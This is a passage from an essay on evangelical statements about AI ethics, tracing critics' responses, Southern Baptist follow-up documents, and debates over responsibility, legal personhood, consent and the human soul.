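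The law can settle who answers for a machine's harm without finding anyone at fault. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* notes that lifts once had human operators, and that when engineers automated them, liability passed to the manufacturer for bad design, the building's owner for bad maintenance or the passenger for misuse. The comparison is imperfect because those lifts followed fixed instructions, while Matthias was worried about machines that learn. But legislators could make manufacturers of learning machines pay for the harm they cause, even if no one could have foreseen it. In 2004 Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which made the gap look wider than it is. By 2023 he was more concerned with power, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

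### Would legal personhood help?

Another way to deal with the gap would be to make the AI system a legal person, so that an injured cyclist could sue it. Pope Leo argued against this on 30 October 2026, when he spoke to AI researchers at a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute organised. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, he said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and leaving injured people to confront "a faceless entity".

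Leo's conclusion is close to Article 3, but his reason is more practical. The signers say that machines cannot be responsible. Leo agrees and adds that a law treating them as responsible would help people who want to avoid blame. One can accept this without any theology. A company that put its riskiest systems into separate legal persons with no money would be hard to sue successfully. Supporters of personhood could answer that each system should have to carry insurance, which would pay the cyclist. But legislators could instead require the manufacturer to carry the insurance, which would also pay the cyclist and keep the manufacturer answerable in court.

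Leo was also more willing than Matthias to do without some machines. In his address *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) told the researchers that people have a duty to refuse some uses of AI when necessary. He valued a reliable system above an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately predict or control, and he encouraged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The signers did not go that far in Article 10, where "oversight or review" might allow a human to look at the decision only after the weapon has fired.

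## Was the statement premature or theologically thin?

Critics complained that the signers had spoken too soon, said too little or involved too few kinds of people. A reply to one complaint does not necessarily answer the others. Russell Moore's argument for preparing churches early, for example, does not justify a badly worded article on medical data. Most of the replies came from Jason Thacker and from writers outside the ERLC, and no reply from Darling is known.

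### Who took part

In The Wall Street Journal, Joshua Swamidass compared the statement with the Lausanne Covenant of 1974, one of the most important declarations in modern evangelicalism. The covenant came out of an open drafting process, and 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted it. Most signers of the AI statement were fairly conservative American Protestants, and Swamidass thought this explained why a text on AI affirmed just war and traditional marriage. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University told Christianity Today that he wished the text were more diverse, "theologically as well as technologically".

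Thacker replied in his nine-month review for the ERLC that the theology was deliberately narrow, because the group wanted to add its own perspective to a wider conversation. That is a fair answer about theology, since sixty-eight people can state their beliefs without convening a world congress. But the statement lost possible allies by covering so much. An evangelical pacifist could agree with everything in it about human worth and still be unable to sign, because Article 10 accepts just war. Some readers also misunderstood whom the signers represented. AI and Faith, a group that brings religious views into AI ethics, welcomed the statement as the first of its kind from a Christian denomination, although the Southern Baptist messengers had not voted on it.

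The signers could have found much broader support for their central claim. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reported that Christian and Jewish leaders met in Rome in October 2025 and declared that all people have inherent dignity because God formed them in his image. The leaders included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Kim later wrote in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026) that "we must shape AI before it shapes us", which is close to the 2019 preamble. The rabbis accepted the teaching from Genesis that God made people in his image, though they could not have signed Article 2, which says that only Jesus can atone for sin.

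Swamidass also complained that almost none of the signers knew much about AI, and that the text often read as if nobody had consulted AI scientists and ethicists. He had used AI in research for more than fifteen years, on problems such as which kidneys surgeons can safely transplant. He was right about most of the signers, but the drafters did consult people who knew the technology. Tripp Parker of Amazon reviewed what AI and Faith called a late-stage draft. A reviewer at that stage can catch mistakes but has little chance to change which questions the drafters address. The ERLC also listed several ethicists among the signers, including Vincent Bacote and C. Ben Mitchell, though they were not necessarily specialists in AI.

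Jonathan Bartlett gave a bolder reply in Mind Matters. He wrote that expertise would have been nice, but that the signers had said almost nothing about AI technology. In his view, they were restating traditional Christian teaching about what humans and machines fundamentally are. He thought theologians had weakened their own discipline for a century by waiting for experts to tell them what to think.

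This argument works well for the claims about human worth in Articles 1 and 12, because a seminary professor does not need to understand neural networks to say that God made people in his image. It works badly for the articles on bias, policing and personal data, where the signers gave practical guidance that could do harm if it was wrong.

The signers were probably wrong in Article 8 to call informed consent "requisite" for collecting and using personal data. Swamidass pointed out that researchers can ethically do without it in many cases. For example, doctors might want to use the records of fifty thousand past transplants to learn which kidneys are likely to fail. Many of the patients would have died or moved away, and the study would pose little risk to them if the researchers protected their identities. US rules allow an ethics board to waive consent for some research of this kind. A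 Christian hospital that took "requisite" literally would have to refuse to do the study, and future patients might die as a result. Neither Bartlett nor Thacker answered this objection. The signers could have met it by writing that consent is *ordinarily* requisite.

### What the signers left out

Some people who liked the statement also thought it was thin. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that it was strong on theology and theory but less so on the practical problems of new technology. Parker praised the drafters for not trying to write a technical paper, but he found them somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the work of developing AI. He also wanted a more positive account of what AI could do for society.

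Thacker answered in the ERLC review that the drafters could not cover every issue in a concise document, and that they wanted it to be timeless. Brevity justifies leaving out a topic, but not treating a central doctrine weakly when one more sentence would have helped. In Article 2 the signers acknowledge that the Fall affected human innovation, but only as a preface to saying that technology can uphold dignity. They could have mentioned the manager who releases a product with a known fault because a rival is about to release one. Advice written to suit every decade also may not help an engineer who has to make a decision this week.

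The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve*, a scornful secular commentary, went further and dismissed most of the text as platitudes. The writer said that most of the Bible passages listed under the articles had little or nothing to do with them. This is exaggerated. Under Article 2, for instance, the signers cite the passage in Exodus where God gives craftsmen the skill to build the tabernacle, which suits an article on human creativity. But the same list includes Genesis 2:25, in which Adam and Eve are naked and unashamed. This may be a mistake for Genesis 2:15, where God puts Adam in the garden to work it. The signers do not explain any of their citations.

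Some of the commentary's other objections rest on misreadings. The writer took Article 1 to forbid using AI to control greenhouse gas emissions, because God gave the care of creation to humans alone. But the signers object only to technology that usurps or subverts that role, and people who use AI to cut emissions are carrying it out. The writer also complained that Article 8 would stop people from selling their own data even with fully informed consent. The signers deny only that consent is the sole ethical test. A company can still wrong a man who agreed to let its app track him if it uses the data to exploit his gambling habit.

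The Humanist was closer to the signers on neutrality than its writer realised. The writer compared AI to a shovel, which is neutral until somebody uses it well or badly, but the signers had denied only that the *use* of AI is neutral. The comparison is a better objection to the ERLC's later view that AI itself is not neutral. It is still a weak one, because AI, unlike a shovel, is trained on millions of documents that may be full of prejudice.

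The same commentary identified two gaps. The first is explainability, which means designing AI so that people can find out how it reaches its decisions. The signers want continual review of military systems and human oversight of bias, but they don't say that someone refused a loan by a bank's AI should be able to learn why. The second is ownership. The writer feared that the few people who own most capital would own even more of it as AI spread. In Article 7 the signers ask churches to care for people who lose their jobs, but they don't address who will receive the money that used to pay those people's wages.

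Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* also defended the statement, praising the signers for making their theology explicit when much of the debate over AI depends on metaphysical assumptions that people rarely examine. This is a merit and makes the statement easier to argue with, but stating assumptions openly doesn't guarantee that people will do much with them.

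### Should questions have come first?

Swamidass was glad that religious leaders were considering AI, but he wanted them to begin with a list of questions instead of a set of convictions. In *Bring The Questions of Artificial Intelligence*, Swamidass (2019) quoted his colleague Jordan Mantha, who feared that a "knee-jerk response" before engaging with the science would lead to superficial theology. Mantha also disliked the idea that science has no values and needs theology to restrain it. He suggested that scientists and Christians, especially Christians who are scientists, should share their concerns and work out a way forward together.

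Thacker thought AI raised old questions in a new setting. If he was right, the signers had no reason to wait before saying that a disabled child is worth as much as anyone else, because no discovery about computers could change that. They had more reason to wait before declaring in Article 3 that no technology could ever be capable of moral agency. They could have listed their questions about machines instead, which would have satisfied much of Swamidass's complaint.

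In The Wall Street Journal, he conceded that AI had shown surprising linguistic, artistic and social abilities, but said that none "even remotely" demonstrated a humanlike mind. "Even remotely" is now much too strong. By 2025 the ERLC was advising pastors about systems that could draft sermons, translate speech in real time and hold conversations that a lonely teenager might prefer to human company. AI may still be mindless, as he believed, since a fluent speaker might have no inner life, but nobody can still support that view by pointing to how little AI can do.

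The signers' prediction that AI would far surpass many human abilities has also held up, and they addressed two practical problems early. In Article 8 they opposed using "generative applications" to distort the truth, three and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Article 6 they condemned sexual uses of AI, which The Humanist attributed to an evangelical obsession. One case in the ERLC's 2025 guide describes a boy who has withdrawn from other people and become attached to a chatbot, with which he discusses sex and self-harm. The signers foresaw part of his trouble, but they wrote about pleasure and marriage and said nothing about a machine as a friend, which the boy seems to have wanted.

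Few churches seem to have been ready for the statement. Collin Hansen of The Gospel Coalition recalled that even in 2023 and 2024 his organisation "couldn't get anybody interested" in talking about AI. By 2026, 61 per cent of American Protestant churchgoers told Lifeway Research that they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. An early statement can still be useful if people can work from it once they become interested, and Southern Baptists did use this one.

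### What Southern Baptists did with it

Southern Baptist messengers passed their resolution on AI in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* reported that the resolution was believed to be the first statement on AI ethics from a major denominational body. Richard Land, a former ERLC president, wrote in the Christian Post (2023) that it passed overwhelmingly, so Southern Baptist support for these ideas no longer depended on the 68 people who signed the 2019 statement.

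The messengers kept the claims that human worth comes from God's image, that people alone are morally responsible for technology, and that God alone can create life. They partly met Parker's complaint about sin by giving the Fall its own clause and using another to criticise developers who sacrifice human dignity for profit and efficiency. They asked governments to regulate AI with care and told users not to deceive or take advantage of people. But the resolution is short and has nothing specific on medicine, war or personal data, so it is thinner than the 2019 text on most practical subjects.

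The ERLC's 2025 guide, *The Work of Our Hands*, supplies much of what Brenner had found missing. It works through twelve problems that a pastor might face. One church wants to use AI to translate for migrants who don't speak English. The ERLC approves, provided someone checks the written translations and the church tries to raise up a leader who speaks the migrants' language. Another church has software that looks up visitors in outside sources and adds details they never gave. The ERLC advises against using that feature. Both answers are specific enough for a pastor to follow the same day. The guide is less useful to an engineer. In the case of a church member who builds AI products, the ERLC encourages him but mostly suggests questions for his pastor to ask him.

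Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) continued in this direction. Lifeway, the Southern Baptist publisher, invited pastors, professors and representatives of every Southern Baptist agency to its headquarters in April 2026, and Thacker was the principal drafter of their text. They named the 2019 statement and the 2023 resolution as foundations and applied them to preaching, counselling, missions and church records. They advised ministers to be open about using AI, and suggested that people might doubt the integrity of a minister who used it in ways he could not be open about. They ruled out AI as a replacement for counselling or personal discipleship. They also wrote that AI tools cannot experience God's saving message, which largely answers a question Russell Moore used to ask his students about whether a church could baptise a robot.

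The Brentwood group did not correct everything. They repeated that consent is "requisite", though they were writing about church records, where Swamidass's medical cases hardly arise. They based human worth on God's love and not on what people do, but then wrote that people show God's image through their "rational, relational, and representative capacities", which a reader could easily take as a return to measuring people by their abilities. Swamidass might also have noticed that Lifeway's description of the participants mentions no engineers. Thacker led the drafting in both 2019 and 2026, so the agreement between the two texts is only weak evidence that others reached the same conclusions independently.

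Southern Baptists also returned to the importance of meeting in person. In June 2026, messengers in Orlando adopted a resolution on gathered worship, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts set of hot-button resolutions, elects officers* (2026). The text in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) does not mention AI, but it rejects virtual substitutes for baptism and the Lord's Supper. Darling had made a similar point about the physical bread and cup in his podcast interview on *The Dignity Revolution*.

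His name is not on any of these documents. The messengers voted on their resolutions as a body, and the ERLC credited its guide to a research team. Lifeway thanked David Dockery, president of Darling's seminary and another 2019 signer, but not Darling. However, it did not list everyone who came to Brentwood.

### A warning about control

In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical ministers with ties to Donald Trump, sent him an open letter about a danger that the 2019 signers had barely considered. In the letter, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they urged the United States to develop AI that cures diseases but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, hosts the letter on its website and shared it with journalists. Perrigo,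 in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, saw it as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups.

The 2019 signers had written that they did not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan. The Humanist called this attitude dangerous, since AI could ruin billions of lives if people were careless with it. A Christian can trust God about the end of history and still worry about the next twenty years, as those who wrote to Trump plainly did. They asked him for an advisory council that would include believers and ethicists, much as Article 11 had called for the public to help shape policy. Like the 2019 signers in Article 7, they were suspicious of a world without work.

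The letter is far less careful about theology. It does not mention the image of God or human dignity, and it tells Trump that he is the world's leader "by Divine Providence". It also insists that America has no alternative to winning the AI race, but should not try to win regardless of the consequences. It does not say what America should do if the quickest way to win is to build the machines it warns about. More people have since signed it, including a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and a Church of England vicar, but Darling is not listed.

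### Starting again with the soul

In June 2026 an unnamed blogger published *Image and Artifact*, a statement of twenty-four articles. In an introductory post, *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?*, the blogger complained that evangelicals had produced little good theology about AI, mostly reacting with alarm or enthusiasm and neglecting the image of God, the soul, idolatry and the limits of human making. The post does not mention the 2019 statement, and the complaint is only partly fair to it. The signers began with the image of God and denied that AI deserves worship, but they never mentioned the soul and gave idolatry little more than a sentence.

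*Image and Artifact* improves on several weak points in the 2019 text. It counts angels as persons, along with human beings and the three persons of the Trinity, which avoids the mistake of assuming that only image-bearers can be persons. It also holds the makers and users of AI accountable for consequences they foresee "or ought to foresee". This standard would excuse the careful programmer of Matthias's robot dog, whom Article 3 seems to blame. The notes cite Augustine and Aquinas, the kind of older writers Jake Meador had wanted to see in Darling's book.

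The new argument about the soul is less successful. Following Aquinas, the author holds that God, not the parents, creates each human soul directly. The author reasons that if even a child's soul has to come from God, engineers certainly can't make one out of circuits. But parents can't make a soul either, so the engineers' inability to make one does not distinguish a machine from a child. The author would need to show that God, who gives the child a soul, would never give one to a machine. The author also says that a machine's apparent understanding is no evidence that it understands anything. "No evidence" is too strong, because we judge whether other people understand us partly by what they say and do.

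Nobody else has signed *Image and Artifact*. The blogger calls it a tentative draft, says that confessional documents should not be the work of one person, and asks readers for corrections.
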